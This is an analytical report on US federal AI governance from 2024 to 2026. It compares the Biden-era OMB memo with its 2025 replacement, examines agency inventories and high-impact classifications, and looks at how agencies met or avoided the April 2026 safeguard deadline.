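Veterans Affairs (VA) has the strongest reported evidence of substantive assessment. It accounted for 145 of the 227 risky uses in December, so the government-wide percentages largely describe this one department. Even if all 82 uses at other agencies had impact assessments, VA must have completed at least 100 for the government-wide share to exceed 80%. By the same reasoning, at least 77 of VA's uses must have had independent evaluations. But at least 85% of its risky uses must also have had extensions,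 so VA had apparently done a lot of assessment work and was still some way from full compliance.

Justice mainly improved its coverage. Vota reports that the department's inventory was about 16 times as long as in 2023, mostly because a department-wide search brought in offices that hadn't reported before. Their systems had presumably been in use for some time without appearing on any list. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025), last updated on January 21, a day after the new government took office, states that officials had applied OMB's presumptions and would go on evaluating uses "on a rolling basis". The department withheld some details for law enforcement reasons. Martorana's percentages and the count of 206 extensions both predate these 124 uses, so they don't show how many had an impact assessment. The evidence that Justice classified these uses, the second-largest group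 of risky uses in the government, is therefore good, but there is very little evidence that it assessed them.

The low numbers elsewhere are harder to interpret, because Interior and Commerce may have been right to report no risky uses. In 2022, according to Lawrence and colleagues, the Geological Survey supplied 55 of Interior's 65 AI uses, and the weather and ocean agency NOAA supplied 36 of Commerce's 49. Much of that is scientific work, which rarely decides anything about a particular person.

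HHS is more puzzling because it reported the most uses of any agency but classed only four as risky, while VA, which also provides health care, classed 145. OMB's lists of uses it presumed risky included medical diagnosis, the allocation of care under public insurance and fraud detection, all of which are close to HHS's work. HHS also does a great deal of research and administration, so the number may be defensible. Checking it would require comparing the department's determinations with what the tools do. If HHS left out uses that belonged in the category, nobody had to answer the safeguard questions for them, and they don't count against any agency's compliance rate.

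None of the government's summaries gives the number of systems that agencies stopped or changed because of an assessment. The extensions could run until December 2025, so officials serving a different president would do much of the remaining work, including deciding whether to keep many of the systems.

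## 2025: the federal rules are rewritten to speed adoption

On January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term, President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 and Biden's orders on equity. This did not end the assessments, because OMB's 2024 rules, M-24-10, also rested on two laws that a president can't revoke, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. Both laws require OMB to give agencies guidance on using AI, so the new administration could rewrite the rules but couldn't do without any. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements still in laws, orders and guidance in July 2025.

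### From rights and safety to dominance and speed

Three days later, Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set the new official purpose. US policy was now to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told senior advisers to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy. If an agency couldn't withdraw such a measure immediately, it was to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10.

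Vought issued the replacement, M-25-21, on April 3, about ten days late. It directs agencies to be "forward-leaning and pro-innovation", to cut bureaucratic restrictions and to treat governance as a way to enable adoption. It also promises strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

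The 2025 rules differed less from those of 2024 than these statements suggest. M-24-10 had also told agencies to remove unhelpful barriers to AI, and its title included "innovation". Protecting the public had been the main reason for the rules, but in 2025 it became a condition of faster adoption, which was now the main aim.

### The two memos clause by clause

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), the fullest comparison of the memos, finds the continuity more striking than the changes. M-25-21 has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700 in its predecessor, and much of its text comes from the earlier memo. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo and may be inclined to think it survived, but is also well placed to notice what was removed. The table compares the main clauses of OMB's 2024 memo with Vought's 2025 rewrite.

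| Clause | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | New and existing AI at all agencies, except in national security systems; intelligence agencies exempt from the safeguards | The same | Kept |
| Trigger | Two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, both with a "principal basis" test | One category, high-impact, with a "principal basis" test | Mostly kept; harm to the environment dropped |
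| Presumed cases | 28 listed purposes, if AI controls or significantly influences the outcome; only the Chief AI Officer can exclude a use, after a risk assessment | 15 listed purposes, if AI is a principal basis for the decision; another official can exclude a use by writing to the Chief AI Officer | Narrowed |
| Testing | Realistic tests should show that benefits will follow and risks are under control, or the agency should not use the AI | Tests and a plan for reducing risk should reflect expected real-world outcomes; no required result | Narrowed |
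| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks, likely failures, people most affected, quality of and gaps in the data | Purpose, benefits, data, effects on rights of using or not using AI, costs, schedule for reassessment, review, signature | Some contents dropped, others added |
| Independent review | Someone outside the project checks that the system works and that benefits outweigh risks | Someone outside the project looks for concerns and gaps in the assessment; the official who signs sees the comments | Narrowed; duty to pass on comments added |
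| Discrimination and equity | Compare performance across demographic groups, look for proxies, reduce disparities, keep monitoring | Describe data on protected groups, plan against unlawful discrimination, monitor for breaches of civil rights law where feasible | Narrowed; equity dropped |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities and seek public feedback | Give users and the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate | Narrowed |
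| Notice | Tell people when a service relies on AI and when AI leads to a decision against them | None, except in pilots where possible | Dropped |
| Appeal | Human review and possible remedy, where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, for all high-impact AI | Kept and slightly widened |
| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, except in fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | None, except in pilots where possible | Dropped |
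| Waivers | For practices that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same grounds; small, short pilots are exempt | Kept; exemption added |
| Publication | Yearly inventory, summaries of waivers and exclusions, totals for uses not listed individually | Yearly inventory, summaries of waivers and exclusions | Mostly kept; totals dropped |
| Duty to stop | Stop non-compliant uses from December 1, 2024, unless OMB grants an extension | Stop non-compliant uses; agencies have until April 3, 2026 to comply | Kept, with a new deadline |

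The cuts mostly removed duties that served the people a tool affects, and most of the remaining duties help an agency find out whether its tool works. Friedler and Selbst trace much of the 2024 memo to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a Biden White House paper that set out five principles. The testing and monitoring duties, which were kept, came largely from the principle of safe and effective systems. The duties on discrimination, notice and human alternatives came from other principles and were cut much more heavily, although the right to a human review remained.

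Friedler and Selbst see this as a move toward risk regulation, which aims to reduce harm overall, and away from rights that individuals can use. The loss of notice also weakens the appeal process that Vought kept, because claimants may not think to challenge a fraud flag that nobody told them about.

OMB may have cut some of the missing text only to shorten the memo. For example, it previously had separate clauses on general monitoring and monitoring for discrimination. After Vought merged the two categories of AI, the discrimination clause looked redundant, and the general clause still mentions civil rights law. Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that such cuts would be hard to interpret without knowing the administration's general hostility to equity policies.

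But brevity doesn't explain why agencies no longer have to compare a tool's performance across demographic groups. The hypothetical benefits tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claims overall, but the rate could be 12% for a group that files one-eighth of those claims and 4% for everyone else. The 2024 rules required the agency to look for such a difference and reduce it if it was discriminatory. Under the 2025 rules, the agency must still plan against unlawful discrimination, but it can test the tool thoroughly and report the 5% without collecting the figures that would reveal the difference.

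The new memo also adds some useful requirements, including the cost summary, a comparison with the existing process in every assessment, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. A benefits agency that made the comparison carefully might well find that only 15% of its fraud flags were correct and that its caseworkers had done better without the tool.

However, the official who accepts the risk can then sign anyway. Vought dropped the 2024 rule against using AI whose benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh its risks. Agencies must still stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but that official has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as proper.

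The December 2024 deadline had already passed, and agencies had extensions for 206 of the 227 risky uses they first reported. M-25-21's most immediate change was to give every agency another year to comply for every use, including those that should already have been compliant. A search for non-compliant tools in mid-2025 would have found few violations, because the new deadline was still months away.

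### How the benefits tool can drop out of scope

The important change to the trigger is that the 2025 list of presumed cases applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. The 2024 list applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome.

This makes the presumption nearly circular. A listed use is presumed to be high-impact only after an official finds that the output is a principal basis for the decision, which is the hardest part of the definition. The presumption then settles only whether the decision matters enough, which is seldom in doubt for parole or public housing.

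In one version of the benefits tool, a flag only opens a review by a caseworker, and payments continue in the meantime. Both lists include detecting fraud against government services. Under the 2024 rules, the safeguards applied to this version by default, and only the Chief AI Officer could exclude it.

Under the 2025 rules, the program manager can reason that the caseworker reads the whole file and makes the decision, so the flag isn't a principal basis for it. The manager writes this down for the Chief AI Officer, who must give it to OMB on request. (The memo isn't quite consistent on this point, because under a table at its end, agencies must report such determinations directly.) The minimum practices then no longer apply. The tool is unchanged and still sends 4,950 honest claimants into a fraud review, along with 900 dishonest ones.

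The manager could also have reasoned that opening a fraud review is itself an action, and that the flag is the only basis for it. If the review delays a later payment or leaves a mark on the claimant's record, its effect may be significant enough to make the tool high-impact. Vought states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a caseworker doesn't automatically exempt the tool. But he adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact, provided its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Officials can therefore find support in the memo whether they want to be careful or to avoid paperwork.

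Two Homeland Security agencies read the phrase differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) excluded uses in the listed categories if the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classed such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. Its reading seems closer to the text, because Vought wrote "*a* principal basis", and a decision can have more than one.

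The list of uses presumed to be high-impact also became shorter. Friedler and Selbst note that it no longer includes election systems or a wide range of educational uses, such as detecting cheating and deciding who gets student aid. Detecting emotions, recommending child custody and choosing whom to audit financially are also gone. These uses can still be high-impact under the general definition, which covers access to education, for example, but the list no longer prompts officials to consider them. Friedler and Selbst conclude that the range of covered AI is "largely consistent" between the memos. That is true of the definitions, but it overstates how similar the lists are.

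### Neutrality in purchased language models

In July 2025 the administration added another purpose through Executive Order 14319. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that ideological bias in AI models can make their output less accurate and names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most destructive examples. In December, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order when they buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

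The guidance has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is missing or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. Brookings considers neutrality a reasonable aim but thinks a truly neutral system is difficult, perhaps impossible, to build.

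These rules cover types of product, whereas the minimum practices cover particular uses of AI. A chatbot that only helps staff draft emails needs no impact assessment, but the contract for it must address both principles. The benefits tool does need an assessment, but if it is an ordinary statistical classifier, the neutrality rules don't automatically apply to it, even when its flags stop people's payments.

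When it seeks bids, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- the policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, often with training information, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

If the agency plans a sensitive use, it can ask for more, such as the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, a list of what its filters block, any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations, or the results of tests on pairs of politically opposed prompts. Most of this evidence comes from the company that wants the contract. OMB doesn't require the agency to test a purchased model for neutrality or to have an independent party test it. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak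 scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB says agencies should add the new terms to those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one.

Vendors face more serious consequences. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant terms material to payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

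Some of this could improve ordinary assessments. In 2024, M-24-10 only recommended that agencies get summaries of a model's training and known limits, whereas buyers of language models now have to ask for them. But "bias", which in 2024 mainly meant that a system treated some groups of people worse than others, mainly means in the 2025 guidance that a model's answers favour an ideology. An agency could satisfy all the neutrality rules and still not know whether its fraud tool makes more mistakes about disabled claimants.

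### Who was left to do the work

Research on older procedures suggests that the substance of an assessment depends more on staff and their authority than on a preamble. The 2024 rules depended on people the government was still hiring. According to Brookings, agencies advertised 184 technical jobs that mentioned AI in 2021 and 318 in 2024. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its report in April 2026, they advertised only 160 full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. If the two counts are comparable, the pace of advertising fell by about half or more.

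Agencies also lost people they had just recruited. New federal employees are easier to dismiss during their probationary period, which lasts up to three years in some agencies. Many of the AI specialists had been in their jobs for less than a year when the administration began cutting the workforce in early 2025. Brookings cites departures from the U.S. Digital Service and cuts to 18F, two teams of government technologists, but can't say how many AI specialists left. Job advertisements are also an imperfect guide to who assesses risk, because a lawyer without "AI" in the job title may read dozens of impact assessments and an AI engineer may never read one.

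The administration announced the U.S. Tech Force, which brings in technical staff from industry and elsewhere for two years, and Vought encouraged agencies to recruit people with experience in "designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems". In the 2024 hiring drive, the government had also looked for people to study AI's effects on society and the legal consequences of misuse. The new emphasis is on people who build AI. Those who have deployed large systems may be excellent testers, but agencies also need people to ask whether a system should be built.

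In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it was eliminating jobs in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates complaints and advises the department's leaders. The office remained, but with far fewer people. Within weeks, Vought's memo required every large agency's AI governance board to include officials responsible for civil rights and civil liberties. The department could still appoint such officials, but they would have fewer colleagues to examine a system or follow up a complaint. It is unclear how much AI work the office had been doing, so the cuts are better evidence of lost capacity than of worse assessments. They are still worrying because the department's best privacy assessments had depended on a well-staffed office with the standing to question a design.

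Older weaknesses also persisted. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting their AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them. Most of that delay occurred under Biden, so the new purpose can't explain it.

### The compliance plans of autumn 2025

M-25-21 required each agency to publish a compliance plan by the end of September 2025. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 of these plans and 14 of the AI strategies that large agencies also had to publish. It found neither document for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies.

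The Justice Department, which had reported the second-largest number of risky uses in the previous inventory, told FedScoop that it was working to post its documents later. Both it and NASA mentioned the government shutdown in their replies. An agency without a published plan may still have been assessing its AI, but publishing a plan is much easier than carrying one out.

The plans that did appear differed only slightly from those of 2024. The Energy Department described its problems with data and computing in almost the same words, and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration also reused parts of their earlier text. The repetition could be the routine that Merton's theory predicts, or the same problems may have remained. The agencies' complaints support the second explanation, since the most common barriers were poor data and outdated computing systems, and many agencies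 also lacked people with AI skills.

These complaints only partly fit Barbaccia's diagnosis. Energy staff were waiting for security approval of new AI services, and the Transportation Department named security and compliance procedures as a source of friction, so bureaucracy was a problem. But FedScoop's summary of the barriers doesn't mention impact assessments. If agencies were slow to adopt AI mainly because of bad data and old computers, cutting risk assessments wouldn't have made them much faster.

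Some agencies had made progress on assessment under the new purpose:

- Homeland Security had written the risk management framework it promised in 2024.
- Energy had set up a working group and written a checklist for identifying high-impact uses.
- Labor described an impact assessment form that its 2024 plan hadn't mentioned.

The Department of Transportation described an existing review committee that advises on possible effects on rights and safety, and a mandatory database that tracks waivers and plans for reducing risk. Officials evidently kept building parts of the procedure after Trump revoked the order that had prompted it. But frameworks and checklists show only that an agency is preparing to assess its tools. FedScoop's account of the plans includes no test results or examples of an agency changing a tool because of an assessment.

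The plans also give little information about waivers. All but three described a process for granting them, although the Securities and Exchange Commission only planned to develop one. No agency reported approving a waiver, and Labor, Veterans Affairs and two smaller agencies said they had found no use that needed one. The absence of approved waivers doesn't show that agencies were complying, because the deadline was still six months away and an agency didn't yet need a waiver to keep using a tool that fell short.

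### Two readings of the changes

The text of the rules strongly supports the view that most safeguards survived, since it keeps the core of the procedure, from testing to the duty to stop. Vought reduced the minimum practices from fifteen to seven, partly by merging them. The shorter list might lead to better work, since agencies had asked for more time on nearly all the risky uses they first reported under the longer one. Homeland Security's framework and Energy's checklist also suggest that some officials took the requirements seriously after the purpose changed.

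Critics can reply that the procedure is now mostly a formality, because fewer systems have to meet these requirements and fewer people are available to apply them. The rewritten presumption makes it easier to exclude a system, and an official below the Chief AI Officer can now do so. The cuts at Homeland Security removed people who might have objected.

The evidence from 2025 supports the critics' view of the rules more than their view of the assessments themselves. The new list of presumed cases is narrower than the old one. A loss of substance in the assessments is much harder to show, because few agencies other than Veterans Affairs had shown much substance before 2025. Government-wide staffing figures can't settle this, because they don't show whether the people who left had been testing or reviewing AI.

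Both readings could also be right about different systems. An agency may carefully assess the tools it acknowledges as high-impact while excluding others that need assessment just as much, which would distort its compliance figures. Suppose an agency has properly assessed 60 of its 100 risky uses, for a compliance rate of 60%. If it then decides that 30 of the other 40 are not high-impact, the rate rises to 60 out of 70, or about 86%, without any new assessments.

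## Early 2026: which federal uses were still classed as high-impact

Agencies first publicly applied the high-impact category in their 2025 inventories. The 43-day government shutdown delayed publication until January 2026, and OMB combined the lists into one file that April. In 2024, OMB had written that the inventory provided transparency about how agencies use AI. On the page for the new edition, the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, it wrote that the collection also "demonstrates American leadership in AI".

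Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses in the new file (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024, they had classed 351 uses (16.5%) as affecting rights or safety, Brookings reports. The number of flagged uses rose by 94, but their share fell by about a quarter. These figures don't show whether agencies removed the label from systems that needed it.

### Two growth rates and two agency counts

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the inventory's growth at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%. The two agree on the total for 2025 but start from different totals for 2024.

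Government Executive started from the December count of 1,757, which was incomplete. The count left out Transportation and Education, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, and it almost certainly left out Justice too. Those three departments account for 360 of the 376 uses that OMB had added by late January. Brookings started from the fuller total of 2,133, so its figure of 69% is better.

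The 70% increase in disclosed federal AI uses in 2025 partly reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, but its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that NASA had not greatly changed its strategy or its actual use of AI. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA had started to list research and development projects that it previously left out. Without NASA, the inventory grew by 51%, from 2,115 uses to 3,186. But OMB moved common commercial tools to a separate list in 2025, which probably kept some entries out of the main file.

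Government Executive counts 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings counts 41. The larger number probably includes agencies with nothing in the main file. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only common commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot, and OMB also required a notice from any agency that used no AI. The 2024 file also included 41 agencies, but not the same ones, since nine reported uses for the first time in 2025.

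### NASA's part in the falling share

NASA flagged none of its uses in 2024 and one in 2025, so it added 407 entries to the total but only one high-impact use. Without NASA in either year, the share falls from 16.6% to 13.9%, a drop of 2.7 percentage points instead of 4.1. NASA's listing of its research therefore accounts for a little over a third of the apparent decline.

NASA may well have been right to class so few of its AI uses as high-impact. Dooren said that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of the agency's AI in the research phase, and that NASA had looked closely at three possible high-impact uses before deciding they did not qualify.

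The rest of the decline is uneven. The table compares OMB's 2024 counts with those in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's 2025 data file.

| Agency | Flagged in 2024 | Flagged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
| Justice | 124 of 240 (52%) | 114 of 314 (36%) |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 (19%) | 55 of 238 (23%) |
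| Energy | 3 of 79 (4%) | 29 of 340 (9%) |
| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 (1%) | 2 of 447 (0.4%) |
| NASA | 0 of 18 (0%) | 1 of 425 (0.2%) |
| All agencies | 351 of 2,133 (16.5%) | 445 of 3,611 (12.3%) |

Veterans Affairs supplied 70 of the 94 additional flagged uses. Justice flagged ten fewer, although its inventory had grown by 74. If it had flagged the same proportion as in 2024, it would have reported about 162 high-impact uses, and more than half of the decline outside NASA would disappear. NASA and Justice therefore account for most of the government-wide decline, and only Justice's part gives much reason to question coverage.

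Some entries have no classification. The Commerce Department, for example, left the category out of its inventory. These entries count toward the total but not toward the high-impact uses, so they lower the high-impact share even though nobody has decided that the systems are low-risk.

### Finding the same system twice

To see whether agencies removed the label from particular systems, researchers have to find each system in both the 2024 and 2025 lists. This is difficult because OMB's 2024 file has no identifiers, OMB let agencies delete the identifiers from their public lists for 2025, and offices rename their tools.

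Brookings was able to match just over 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of the 207 matched uses flagged in 2024, 175 (about 85%) kept the label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded tools include some that help FBI field offices sort through threats. Eight uses gained the label, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

Brookings traced 207 of the 351 flagged uses (59%). Searching by name could miss reclassified tools in particular, because an agency that changes a tool's classification may also change its title. This seems to have happened at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In 2024 it listed a safety-impacting tool called "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions", for reports about the safety of children released from its care. The 2025 inventory has a very similar tool called "Structuring Notice of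 Concern Data", which HHS classed as not high-impact.

Das and colleagues matched entries more broadly. They first linked entries with the same or nearly the same title. For the rest, they scored possible pairs on how closely the titles, descriptions and offices agreed. One researcher then reviewed the 186 most plausible pairs and accepted 170. The researcher matched "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" with the later "Taxpayer 90", but kept a "Climate Change Assessment Tool" separate from an "Asset Assessment Tool".

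They traced 272 of the 351 flagged uses, or 77%. Of those, 228 (84%) kept the label. That is almost the same proportion as in the Brookings study, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend much on the matching method. In addition, 13 uses that had been outside both risk categories in 2024 became high-impact. Depending on what happened to the 79 untraced uses, agencies may have kept the label on between 65% and 87% of the original 351. Some of the 79 probably no longer exist, since the Agency for International Development, which the government closed in 2025, had reported 17 flagged uses.

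The flagged share fell mostly because of entries that are new, or look new because their names changed, rather than because old systems lost their label. Das and colleagues found 1,332 uses in both years, of which agencies flagged 272 (20.4%) in 2024 and 249 (18.7%) in 2025. Of the 2,279 entries in the 2025 file with no match in 2024, agencies flagged only 196 (8.6%), or about 10% excluding NASA.

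That is partly reassuring. Agencies may have listed their riskiest systems first and added chatbots and research projects later. But matching can't detect a risky system that an official screened out when first listing it, because there is no earlier label to compare. If the narrower list of presumed cases reduced coverage, much of the effect could be among these new entries, and finding it would require checking what the tools do.

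### The 110 presumed cases

If a use is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes but the agency decides it doesn't meet the definition, the agency records it as "presumed high-impact but not high-impact". The 2025 file has 110 such uses, which are not included in the 445. Adding them would give 555 uses, or 15.4% of the inventory. Without NASA, the share would be about 17%, slightly higher than in 2024.

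The 110 exclusions are worth checking, but they are a poor estimate of how many systems lost safeguards. The 2024 figure also left out any presumed cases that Chief AI Officers had excluded, so 15.4% and 16.5% don't measure quite the same thing. Of the 61 presumed cases that Das and colleagues traced back to 2024, agencies had flagged only 16 at the time, and another 44 had been in neither risk category. For those 44, the new label probably improved the public record, because it shows that the agency listed the system as a presumed case and then excluded it.

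Agencies gave a reason for 109 of the 110, but many of the reasons are hard to check. Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts among them. Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, stating that the output is not a principal basis for a significant decision. Justice had classed one of the 32, LexisNexis Accurint, as rights-impacting in 2024, and it described the outputs identically in both years. In several entries, Energy stated that the system is still in development and that its impact has not been determined, which is a reason to postpone the decision.

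Other explanations are more detailed. Homeland Security wrote that staff may use one tool's results only as investigative leads and may not base enforcement action on them. An inspector could check case files to see whether staff follow these limits.

HHS gave a similarly specific reason for a Palantir system that handles information about parents separated from their children at the border. Border officials send the information as free text, and the tool extracts the details and checks whether any are missing. HHS classed the system as safety-impacting in 2024, but in 2025 it decided that such narrow work was not a principal basis for any decision. That argument is reasonable. However, FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who points out that there is very little margin for error when the people affected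 are separated children.

The retitled tool for safety reports is more troubling. In 2024, HHS wrote that the tool would recommend which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 entry mentions only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete. Removing the ranking function would be a good reason to change the classification, but if HHS removed only the description of it, a child whose report is ranked near the bottom faces the same risk as before.

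An agency that moves a use straight to "not high-impact" doesn't have to give a reason, and agencies gave none for 18 of the 28 traced uses that made this move. Two offices also disagreed about PATTERN, a scoring system that estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend. Brookings notes that it has been linked to eligibility for early release. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. The two offices might use the scores differently, but it would be strange if the bureau that runs the prisons had the less consequential use.

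### Changes around the April deadline

An agency could avoid the April 3 deadline for the minimum practices by reclassifying a use as not high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identifies three such reclassifications in April.

The Energy Department changed two AI tools that its Oak Ridge National Laboratory had listed as high-impact, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, to not high-impact. According to FedScoop, they were the department's only deployed high-impact uses. The original label may have been too cautious. Copilot for Microsoft 365 mostly helps office staff write, search and summarize, and OMB includes tasks like these on its list of everyday uses. Copilot Studio is less clear-cut because staff can build their own assistants with it, so the risk depends on what they build. Energy didn't respond to FedScoop's request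 for comment.

The third was a records management system at the Environmental Protection Agency. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) dates one of the revised files April 7, four days after the deadline. Filing records seldom determines anyone's rights, so this change may also be correct. EPA told FedScoop only that its offices were confirming the status of their AI uses and applying the necessary oversight.

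The timing of these three changes suggests that the deadline prompted them, but it doesn't show that they were wrong, since a deadline can make an office read the definition properly for the first time. Three ordinary-sounding tools is also few compared with 445, though Justice, HHS and Homeland Security had not yet published updates.

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, moving a few uses out of the high-impact category and one into it. It said it had removed a search tool covering visa applicants' data because the output was not a principal basis for any decision. It gave no reason for removing Customs and Border Protection's "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity", and it deleted the answers about safeguards that it had published earlier. The use it added was "Answer Engine", a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s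 updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports these changes. In it, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complains that the department discloses less about a system as soon as it decides the system is less risky.

Agencies can also avoid reporting on the safeguards by keeping the high-impact label but changing a system's stage of development, since only deployed uses have to report. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired around the deadline. If the department actually stopped using them, it followed the rules. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage in July, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Only small, short pilots are exempt, and the agency didn't explain why the tool now qualified as one.

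### The dispute over "principal basis"

Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades that Brookings found by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Anex-Ries suspects that some agencies read it opportunistically to avoid the safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, who helped write the Biden administration's rules, objects that high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides, so it is often hard to say what the principal basis was. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

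Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it would cover far more. It would include the search tool a caseworker uses to find a claimant's file and the software that transcribes an interview, because both are part of the process. An agency with few qualified assessors could spend months on such tools before assessing its fraud model. A threshold based on how much the AI affects the outcome focuses assessments where mistakes are likely to do the most harm.

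There is also an argument for letting agencies apply that threshold themselves. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that a clinical tool poses different risks from a benefits or policing tool, and that agencies need flexibility to judge those risks in context. But Langevin distinguishes differences in risk from differences in procedure. If each agency develops its own process for interpreting the rules, people's protection will depend partly on that agency's staff and resources.

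The test works worst for tools that decide whose case staff look at first. The Social Security Administration uses one model to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly, and others to pick out decisions that probably contain an error. A human makes the final decision, but the models affect how long people wait and how closely anyone examines their claim. Das and colleagues found that agencies had classed almost half of such sorting tools as high-impact. Some of the rest may be harmless, but human involvement in the final decision isn't a sufficient reason to exclude them from the high-impact category.

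Because the 2024 definitions also used the phrase, it can't by itself explain the 2025 reclassifications. To check whether an exclusion is justified, an agency could record how often caseworkers reject the tool's suggestion, and have some of them decide a sample of cases without seeing it. The second step matters because caseworkers may rarely reject suggestions either out of habit or because the tool is usually right. OMB doesn't ask for these figures in the inventory. In 2024 it did ask whether a rights- or safety-impacting system could make a significant decision without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were no, but it dropped the question in 2025.

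## April 2026 onward: whether agencies carried out the required safeguards

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the minimum practices to every high-impact use or discontinue that use. On April 15, Brookings reported that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the safeguard information that OMB required. That figure mostly reflects how agencies filled in a form rather than widespread disobedience.

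A use counts as incomplete if the answer to any of the nine questions is missing. If agencies had answered each question for 80% of their uses and the gaps fell at random, only about 13% of uses (0.8⁹) would have all nine answers, and the other 87% would be incomplete.

The gaps were probably concentrated at Veterans Affairs (VA), which has almost half of all high-impact uses. FedScoop found that VA added its risk management sections only in an update around the deadline, and OMB's combined file seems to lack those answers. VA's late paperwork may therefore account for much of the 85%.

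The figure isn't clear evidence of decline either. In December 2024, 91% of the risky uses had an extension, but an extension isn't the same as a missing answer, so the two percentages can't show a trend. In both years, though, most risky systems seem to have had safeguards that were unfinished or that the agency hadn't documented publicly.

### Blank answers and "in-progress" answers

An agency may have done the work even if its answer is blank. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), a report by VA's Office of Inspector General, covers the months before the update. The inspectors found that VA was already applying the safeguards to at least one high-impact tool, although the public list didn't show this work.

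VA described its risk management in less detail in 2025 than in 2024. Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that the department might be taking the same care and publishing less about it, but that the missing detail left "a lot less confidence" that it was still taking that care.

An "in-progress" answer is more informative than a blank, because the agency is reporting that the work isn't finished. Brookings found such answers even for systems that were already operational.

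Some counts of empty fields are almost useless as a measure of compliance. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* reports that the risk management fields in Homeland Security's inventory appeared to be more than 80% empty across all records. But the department had classed only 55 of its 238 AI uses as high-impact, and the fields were not required for the other 77%, so even a perfect inventory would have been at least 77% empty.

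### Replies to FedScoop's inquiry

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply by April 3. Several had updated their inventories, so their replies can be compared with their own entries.

| Agency | Reply to FedScoop | Updated inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Nine answers for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; four other uses no longer listed as deployed |
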